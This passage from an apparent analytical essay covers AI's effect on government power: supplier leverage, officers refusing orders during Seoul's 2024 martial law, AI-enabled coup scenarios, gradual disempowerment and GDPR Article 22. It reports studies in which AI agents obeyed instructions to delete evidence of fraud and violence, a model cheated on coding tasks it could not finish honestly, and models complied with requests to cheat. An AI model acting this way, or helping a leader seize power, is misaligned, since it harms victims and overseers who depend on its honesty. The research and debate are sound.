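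Shared errors can make a second check much less effective. Suppose the benefits office runs each of its 96,000 claims a year through two models, each wrong 5% of the time, and sends any disagreement to an officer. If the models' errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.25% of claims, so the check misses 240 wrong decisions a year. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the check misses 2,400. Before paying for a second model, the office should test both on the same claims and count the errors they share.

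An office can change suppliers more easily if it keeps its records, instructions and test cases in formats that other systems can read, and if its contract requires the supplier to help with the transition. It can also rehearse a switch by running a week's claims on another model each year. This would reveal hidden ties to the supplier, such as letters that only the current agent can produce. These measures do little to preserve the office's ability to work without any model, which depends on the staff it has kept.

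An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives an institution more independence because the developer cannot withdraw a copy the institution already holds. The Pentagon had much of this protection with Claude, since Anthropic could not alter or disable the deployed copy, but it still worried about new versions. An institution using an open-weight model has the same problem if it relies on the developer for improvements. It also needs its own computers and engineers, or it will depend on whoever runs the model for it.

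A publicly owned model would remove the private supplier's leverage over price and terms. But a single state model used by every agency would spread faults as widely as a private one, and the government would control both the model and its use. There would then be no outside company to refuse a government's demand, as Anthropic did. Public ownership is safer if agencies can choose other models and if a body independent of ministers controls changes to the state model.

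Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for keeping AI companies' economic power from becoming political power. Regulators could, for example, block mergers between leading suppliers or stop cloud companies from making it expensive to leave. But he expects governments to work against such measures. They may exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals, and then draw the companies into the national security state.

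More competition can also make firms more likely to drop human review. In the two-firm example, competitors would drop it at some levels of damage where a monopolist would keep it. Breaking up a dominant supplier could therefore reduce its leverage but increase the pressure to cut checks, unless liability also rises.

These remedies do little about a government's leverage over its suppliers, and having several suppliers can increase it. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. A company that can be replaced in seven months has little power to refuse, so courts and legislatures have to protect against misuse of that leverage. Congress could, for instance, require the government to hear a domestic supplier before designating it, except in a real emergency, and limit the designation to suppliers likely to deceive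 or sabotage their customer.

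## What changes when AI replaces officials and soldiers

Like suppliers, officials and soldiers can refuse a government. A ruler needs thousands of them to collect taxes, make arrests and control the streets, and any of them can refuse an order, delay it, report it or resign. This limits the ruler even where the law gives officials and soldiers no veto. If AI agents and robots take over their work, the limit remains only if those systems also refuse some orders.

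### Who refused orders in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional authority to demand that martial law end. As lawmakers gathered to vote, commanders received orders to drag them out. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names seven people who refused or stalled that night. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) adds an eighth, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun.

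| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang, Capital Defense Command | Let the troops' helicopters into Seoul's airspace | Refused three times because the unit did not clearly state its purpose |
| Col. Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops to wait and not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island |
| Lt. Gen. Kwak Jong-geun, head of the Army's special forces | Drag lawmakers out | Had sent troops to the Assembly, but says he defied this order as clearly illegal |
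| Lt. Col. Kim Hyung-ki, special forces | Drag lawmakers out and disperse citizens | Responded passively |
| Col. Yoon Bi-na, military counterintelligence | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected, with her office's six other lawyers, that this would violate the constitution |
| Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young, Army 1st Corps | Set up a joint command room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
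| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Arrest lawmakers and locate people on a list | Sent police to the Assembly, but did neither |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help the troops arrest the people on the list | Did not carry it out |

Martial law began at 22:27, the helicopters arrived at 23:40, and the lawmakers voted to demand its end at 01:02. Wang (2025) argues in the newspaper column *Who do the soldiers stand for?* that Yoon would probably have succeeded without the officers' delays. If the helicopters had come 40 minutes sooner, the troops would have had about two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes. But 82 minutes may have been enough to clear the building if the soldiers had tried, so the restraint of the soldiers already there probably mattered as much as the late arrival.

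Much of the evidence is testimony from officers who had reason to present themselves well after martial law failed. Kwak first said that the defence minister had given him the order. He later told lawmakers that Yoon himself had said in a phone call to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). Both the minister and Yoon denied it, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). Another general, Lee Jin-woo, told prosecutors that Yoon had instructed, "Four soldiers should enter and bring one person out each", according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024). Lee later declined to confirm publicly that Yoon had given such an order.

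In February 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had meant to paralyse the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*).

### How AI could remove the check

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free a leader from depending on people. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers. A leader who could replace them with personally loyal AI systems would not have to win anyone's support. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' work, and after a coup the leader could replace even the allies who had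 helped. This could happen without any malfunction, because the danger comes from AI that obeys the leader.

Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to be this obedient by default, since governments and armies will face pressure to make their systems follow the law, but they worry about how a leader might overcome that pressure. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president demands AI officials with minimal legal checks. Some human officials resign, but the courts allow the change. They also warn that someone could give AI systems loyalties hidden from the institutions that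 use them.

A coup might need only a minority of the armed forces. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A small group can therefore succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won. Davidson says an AI-enabled coup could likewise succeed if 10% of military systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

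The argument assumes that AI surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyberattacks, that robots can fully replace soldiers, and that institutions are willing to deploy both. In April 2025, the Forethought report described such AI as much more advanced than any AI at the time, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

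Part of this check could disappear before robots can replace soldiers, because several of the people who resisted in Seoul were doing office work. An AI agent could approve flights, give legal advice or locate the people on a list. Soldiers would still have to drag lawmakers out, but they would arrive sooner and have a legal opinion supporting the operation.

Copies of one model would also vary less than the people they replace in whether they refuse an order. Suppose an order fails if any one of ten officers refuses, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten comply only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If ten copies of one model replace them and always respond alike, with a 20% chance of refusing together, the order succeeds 80% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so the gap would be smaller in practice. A model that reliably refused would block the order every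 time.

The scenarios are weakest on the transition, when a government still needs people to design, buy, test and install the systems that will replace its staff. Those people can refuse, as the colonels did. Davidson and his co-authors describe how such resistance might fail but don't estimate how often it would. Resistance is harder to organise at this stage because a procurement officer who approves an obedient clerical agent isn't asked to do anything as plainly wrong as dragging out a lawmaker.

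### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

Experiments offer some evidence on whether machines carry out orders that people would refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. Several used a standard test of honesty, in which participants privately observe ten die rolls and earn one US cent per point they report.

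In the first main study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. The machine conditions differed in how explicitly people had to ask the machine to cheat.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report after each roll | About 75% |
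| Chose honest or dishonest example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern, with the most cheating when they could state a goal and leave the method to the machine. A president could likewise tell an AI system to "restore order" without saying who should be dragged out or by whom. In South Korea, prosecutors had witnesses because somebody had to give commanders specific instructions.

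The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, participants wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income on average (82.9%) than a human (85.0%). Vague controls made people much more dishonest, while having a machine assistant instead of a human one made little difference by itself.

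The larger difference was in obedience. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that human assistants followed 42% of requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task, while OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human assistants who refused gave up the chance to earn a bonus.

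In the same experiments, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which like GPT-4 date from 2023 and 2024, all mostly complied. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. A government relying on such bans would have to foresee and explicitly prohibit each kind of misconduct.

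Inflating a die roll for a few cents is much less serious than helping with a coup. Many people who would inflate a roll for a stranger would refuse to arrest a lawmaker, and the same might be true of AI models.

### What newer models refuse

Later tests with higher stakes suggest that the answer depends heavily on the model. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models in the job of monitoring messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then sends a message saying he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the model to delete the employee's messages.

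Each model went through the scenario ten times. Seven deleted the evidence every time, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large. Four never did: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee every time. Overall, the agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was in both sets of experiments, followed 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible on die rolls but never deleted evidence of violence, so a model's obedience in a trivial task is a poor guide to its behaviour in a serious one. However, Rivasseau used only one scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

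AI models refuse requests to take power more often when more people would lose it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with requests for help gaining or removing power. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. The rate rose from 13.8% when the power would be taken from an individual to 41.3% when it would be taken from a whole society, so the models still gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from about 1% to 35%.

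Refusing every such request would be wrong, since people also take power from others by winning a promotion or an election. The requests in Martorell and colleagues' test did not specify a method, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily the models help with an ambition than of how they would respond to a plainly unlawful order.

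A model's answers to written dilemmas can differ from its behavior. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose a dishonest shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. These results are a reason for an army to test refusal in realistic exercises rather than rely on a model's written answers, although they aren't evidence about obedience, because nobody had told the models to cheat.

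### The case for replacing people

Human staff are an unreliable check too. By Wang's account, most of the generals in Seoul tried to carry out Yoon's orders, while the field officers stalled. General Lee said he had trusted that the president's decision was legitimate, according to StratNews Global's *South Korea*. The police chief who refused to arrest lawmakers still sent officers to the Assembly, and other army corps sent troops when Ryu's did not.

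Yoon also got an earlier order carried out in secret. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the court reduced his sentence from 30 years for ordering drones into Pyongyang around October 2024. Prosecutors say he did this to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The court gave the former defence minister the same term and the former counterintelligence chief 10 years. A covert flight needs fewer people than martial law does, and they may not know its purpose, so there are fewer chances for anyone to object. Robodebt also went ahead despite officials' doubts about its legality.

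Köbis and colleagues point out that machines may also leave better evidence. South Korean courts have had to compare conflicting memories of phone calls, whereas an AI system could record every order word for word, with the time and the sender. These records would deter unlawful orders only if the leader could not delete them and someone outside the leader's control could read them. In most of Rivasseau's runs, the agent itself destroyed the evidence when its superior asked.

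Another argument is that developers could build AI to refuse unlawful orders more consistently than people do, because an AI system has no pension, promotion or family for a leader to threaten. The helicopters were refused under a simple rule, that a flight into the capital must have a clear purpose, and software could apply that rule at least as firmly as a colonel. Forethought recommends that developers require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that governments never let one person command enough military AI to stage one. The models that always refused to delete evidence show that such refusals are technically possible, at least in a simple case.

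### The dilemma between obedience and refusal

An AI soldier that always obeys gives its commander unchecked force, but one that can refuse orders has more autonomy, because it decides which to follow. If its judgement is poor, or if it pursues goals nobody intended, it could refuse lawful orders when a country most needs them carried out.

The legal judgement can be very hard. Ryu advised within hours that Yoon's declaration was unconstitutional. The Constitutional Court agreed four months later, in April 2025. An AI system would have to judge the same question in minutes, perhaps with false information from the person giving the order. A president may also have a good reason to declare martial law, such as an invasion, and people could die if the system mistakenly refused.

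Even a low error rate could make an AI's refusals hard for an army to accept. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are unlawful, and its AI refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would correctly refuse 9 orders and wrongly refuse about 100. Because more than nine in ten refusals would be mistaken, commanders would reasonably demand a way to override the system. But they could also use that override on the 9 unlawful orders the AI had correctly refused. The Pentagon made a similar demand for control when it objected to Anthropic's restrictions.

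Whoever writes the rules for refusal also gains power, and may write them to protect the government instead of the public. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with authoritarian states' influence operations abroad, and most did so at least some of the time. When claims were factual but critical of China, all but one of the Chinese-developed models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with similar harmless claims. The benchmark does not establish why, but it shows that models can refuse selectively in ways that favour a state, so their ability to refuse does not guarantee that they will uphold the law.

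The autonomy needed for refusal depends on what the AI does next. A system that only declines takes no new action, and people who think it was wrong to refuse can still do the job themselves. GPT-5.2 went further in Rivasseau's scenario when it tried to summon help against the chief executive's wishes. Most people would approve of that, but an army might not want weapons that act against their commander whenever they conclude that he has broken the law.

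Declining is therefore the safer design, but it provides less protection. Inaction worked in Seoul because Yoon needed soldiers to act and few would. It would work much less well in Davidson's example, where a loyal tenth of the force acts while the rest stands by. To stop that coup, the other systems would have to resist, either on their own initiative or because people commanded them to.

One compromise is for the AI to pause when an order looks unlawful and refer it to several people who do not answer to the commander, such as military judges or members of the legislature. The AI then only has to recognise that an order is doubtful, and people make the final decision. But this works only if those people have enough time and information, and if the leader cannot choose or dismiss them. Review would also be slow in a real attack, so an army would probably want to exempt urgent orders, and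 a leader planning a coup could then avoid review by calling his orders urgent.

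## Whether gradual delegation could end human influence for good

People could lose their influence even without someone like a president using an army of obedient AI to try to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, each of which makes sense to whoever makes it. People would then be disempowered, meaning that they could no longer in practice shape, challenge or reverse the decisions that govern them. The paper argues that this loss could be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems.

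### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is the institutions' own need for human labour and thought, which makes it costly for them to neglect people. They think this need may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

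1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI reduces that need by doing the work better or more cheaply.
3. As the need falls, votes, strikes and consumer choice lose force, and institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. The combined loss may become irreversible, because people no longer have the means to undo it.

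The second premise depends on competitive pressure to delegate. Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, since people who lose influence in one area might use their influence in another to regain it.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, and they rely on most citizens obeying the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed rulers to build more responsive states.

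But being needed is not enough to protect people. Slave owners depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything their plantations produced, and still treated them brutally. Workers gain influence when they can also withhold their work, so a narrower premise is sounder: institutions tend to serve people whose cooperation they need and who can refuse it.

Governments also look after people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people too disabled to work. This suggests that votes, law and ordinary decency give some protection to people without economic leverage. But pensioners live among millions of working voters who expect to retire one day, so their position does not show what would happen if hardly anybody worked.

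### Whether AI will remove the need

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work, such as deciding what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs because it may eventually do the complex work too. Delegation has moved slowly in Albania and the UAE, which suggests that this forecast could take longer to come true than the technology alone would allow.

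Wages may give workers little warning. In the paper's simple model, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it. If that is right, workers would have the most leverage to demand safeguards while rising pay gives them little reason to do so.

People could also lose influence while growing richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays workers 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, while total pay rises to 90. Workers are 50% better off, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 9%. Unless they own assets or receive public money, their spending has much less influence on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, called absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle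 to afford necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous.

### What oil states show about taxes

If AI does most of the work, governments will have to tax the profits from AI instead of people's wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. On this account, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army.

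Political scientists have tested this idea for decades. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. It found tentative support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may weaken demands for democracy, and oil money can pay for internal security forces. Oil wealth may also leave fewer people in industrial and service jobs, which makes the population less likely to press for democracy. The third explanation is closest to the fear about AI, because it concerns people's work as well as their taxes.

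Other researchers dispute this "resource curse". Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. For example, weak institutions might both keep a country a dictatorship and prevent it from developing other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make a country more authoritarian. In many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

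Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil, and then governments took control of it. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder moves to democracy in the later period.

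This research supports a limited version of the premise about taxes. Money that rulers control without having to ask citizens for it seems to help existing autocracies survive, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

AI income could affect citizens more than oil income does, because oil states still need people to teach, police and run offices, and AI could reduce that need too. But most oil states own their oil, while AI profits are earned by companies. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies might come to depend on them, which would shift power to their owners rather than free the government from depending on anyone.

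### How a loss in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people used their political influence to protect their economic influence, for example by electing a government that shares out the profits of AI, they would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the government with their taxes would depend on it for their income. The government would gain leverage over them just as it needed them less, and a later government could use the payments to punish opponents.

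Companies can likewise turn wealth into political and cultural influence. The paper's example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Many governments later banned tobacco advertising, raised cigarette taxes and restricted where people could smoke, and smoking fell. The industry's economic power delayed these measures for decades, and many people died as a result, but it did not prevent them. It is harder to say whether similar measures would succeed after AI had replaced many of the doctors, journalists and lawyers who brought these about.

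The argument about culture is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and art as things that compete to spread. Until now, only people could spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from each other's work could keep spreading such an idea even if no people believed it.

Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, developers trained later models on text that included those posts, and a few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But people spread the posts because they found them interesting, and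 the harm was small, so the case is weak evidence that a culture could thrive without serving people.

### Ownership and votes

People who lose their wages could still own shares in the companies that use AI, directly or through pension funds, which would let them receive the profits and choose the directors. This is a serious objection to the claim that the end of human work would end human influence. But share ownership would protect people unequally. Those who own nothing would depend on redistribution, and even owners would need a state willing and able to enforce their rights.

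Ownership may also lose its value as a source of power when an economy changes quickly. In an essay cited by Kulveit and colleagues, Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that an early lead in wealth may not last, but the entrepreneurs were people too, so it does not show that humans as a whole could lose control. For the comparison to hold, AI systems would have to control wealth themselves, or run companies so independently that the owners' decisions hardly mattered.

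Votes could also survive the loss of wages, and Norway's history suggests that established democracies do not need income tax from every citizen to stay democratic. The counterargument is that a vote has force only if elected politicians can carry out their promises. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make the decisions but rely on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. An elected government could then give the AI new instructions without being able to tell whether it had followed them. Keeping enough independent experts to check would preserve much of the vote's value, so the outcome depends partly on how much fallback capacity governments choose to fund.

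### AI that represents people

If developers can make AI that reliably serves its user, everyone could have a capable representative. If an agent stopped a claimant's benefits by mistake, her own AI system could find the error, file an appeal within minutes and compare her case with thousands of others. People who received Robodebt notices had no such help. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such "AI delegates", partly because they could keep up with AI-run institutions that move too fast for people.

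They do not think aligning each system with its user would be enough, since advice that is good for each party can still produce a bad result for all. In the earlier example of two competing firms, an AI adviser loyal to either firm would correctly tell it to drop human review if the firm bore only a small part of the damage. The public would be worse off even though both advisers had worked as intended.

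However, loyal AI could also help people solve such problems together. It could warn citizens about the combined effect of many small decisions and negotiate agreements that bind all the parties. People would still need leverage to benefit from this help. For example, an AI representative can write an excellent appeal for a claimant, but this helps her only if a court or office has to answer it and the company that supplies the AI is not working for the other side.

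### Correcting course in time

The slow pace of delegation is a reason for hope. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but gradual delegation would allow many elections, court cases and public scandals while people still had influence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, which strengthens this objection.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that intervention is still possible, and propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on the assets AI systems may own. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each limit means forgoing some benefit, which creates a reason to evade it. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the whole process.

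That is a fair description of the state of research, but a society does not need one complete plan to correct its mistakes. It needs to notice them while it can still act. Robodebt shows that a democracy can reverse a harmful automated system, but also that this can take more than four years when officials hide the problem. Correction would be least reliable if the damage were a loss of influence with no visible victims, because courts and newspapers would have no obvious case to take up.

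### When a loss of influence is permanent

Most of the dependence described in earlier sections could be reversed, though with some difficulty. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) therefore set a stricter standard for catastrophe. They define permanent human disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous.

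By this standard, neither delegation nor dependence is enough to end human influence for good. People may still have the right to decide, other systems or staff to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The benefits office that depends on its agent could still hire and train officers, and the US military was able to replace Claude. Even if every ministry in a country were as dependent as that office, the country could return the work to people as long as somebody had the authority to order it and people could relearn the work.

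The best reason to think people could lose influence for good is that a state run by AI could survive without their work or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues note that past societies, however cruel, eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, because they ran on human effort. A state run by AI could neglect those needs without collapsing, and its security forces might prevent protests before they began. Even so, the loss would be permanent for humanity only if it were worldwide. A country that had kept people in charge could help others recover, unless AI-run countries had become strong enough to overpower it.

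Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence, and they do not estimate the overall probability. The table uses an invented example to show how much that probability depends on the individual steps. It takes the first of the five premises as true and gives each of the others a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have come true.

| Step | Lower estimate | Chance of getting this far | Higher estimate | Chance of getting this far |
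|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes most of the need for people | 0.5 | 50% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Votes and consumer choice lose force | 0.4 | 20% | 0.8 | 64% |
| The losses reinforce one another | 0.3 | 6% | 0.8 | 51% |
| The loss becomes permanent | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.8 | 41% |

None of the estimates in the table is absurd, but the probability of permanent disempowerment is 34 times as high under one set as under the other. Halving the probability of any one step halves the overall probability, so a safeguard that works at only one step is valuable even if safeguards at the other steps fail.

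Estimating the chance of each step separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, however. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI comes to do nearly all work. If it does, each of four further steps has a 90% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. The overall chance of each step is then 34%, and multiplying four of those gives 1.3%. The actual chance that all four happen is 19.7%, nearly all of it from cases in which AI does nearly all work. The premise that losses reinforce one another implies this kind of connection between the steps.

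Some researchers hold views near the top of the range. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence in a way that led to extinction. Four steps would need an average probability of about 84% to reach 50% overall, and extinction would require further steps beyond the loss of influence.

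The stricter standard helps define an existential catastrophe, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to act. Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent until it is too late to prevent it, and losing self-government for two centuries would be terrible even if people then recovered it.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The risks are categories from the AI Risk Repository. One is "loss of human agency", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises as delegation that may leave people disempowered or less able to shape a fulfilling life.

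| | Centralisation of power | Loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by expected severity | 4th of 24 | Outside the top five |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if practices don't change | 18% | More than 5% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 11% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Rank among experts' top concerns | 2nd, chosen by 23.5% | Outside the top five |

The panel therefore seems to expect more harm by 2030 from people or companies gaining power through AI than from people handing decisions over to it. But the top five risks were nearly tied on severity, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The category for centralised power also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly about inequality.

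Loss of agency may also have ranked lower because of how the survey defined harm. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide authoritarian lock-in. A prosperous society that slowly lost the ability to govern itself would be hard to place on that scale. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. Five years is also short for a process that could take decades.

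The percentages are experts' opinions and are probably high. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is also not an independent test of the gradual disempowerment argument, because Saeri and colleagues cite that argument as one possible explanation of why centralised power is hard to reverse.

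### What Claude conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour rather than opinion. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that might lead users to believe false things about the world, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

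Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent word for word. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations. Training models to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse.

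The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next or would have done without Claude. Even a low rate can affect many people. At a rate of one in 2,000, every 100 million conversations would include 50,000 with that potential.

Neither the survey nor the conversations can show whether a whole society is losing control of its institutions. The experts in the survey estimated future harm and did not measure people's present influence. The conversations show how individuals use AI, which can differ from how much control they have over institutions. A man who lets Claude write all his messages could still vote in an election that changes the government, and a benefits agent that no court can overrule could cut off the income of a woman who never talks to a chatbot.

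Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that come closer, such as the shares of national income that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how far democratic procedures still change outcomes. These would track a loss of influence but not whether people could recover it. To measure that, a government could record whether institutions obey when a court or parliament orders them to take a decision back from an AI system, how long this takes, and whether people can then do the work.

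## Laws that reserve decisions for people

A court can more easily order a government to take a decision back from an AI system if a law already reserves that decision for people. Europe and the United States both have such laws. Some require a person to make the decision, some let the people affected ask for a person to intervene afterwards, and others require a person to supervise the system.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

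The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions about individuals in most public and private roles, from granting loans to stopping benefits, if the decision is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly serious effects on the person. The system need not use AI, so the article would probably have covered a European version of Robodebt.

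Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU treated it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, so an institution can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

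The second exception matters most for public roles, because a government can exempt its own offices from the prohibition by law. Germany's social security code, for example, lets an office issue a decision entirely by machine if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it.

National data protection authorities enforce Article 22. They can order an organisation to stop violating it, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its authorities may also fine public bodies.

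The word "solely" makes it easy to comply in form only, by having an official approve whatever the system proposes. Regulators do not accept this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that they expect a reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision and knows enough to judge the evidence behind it. But it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a person really made a decision, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

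### When a credit score is a decision

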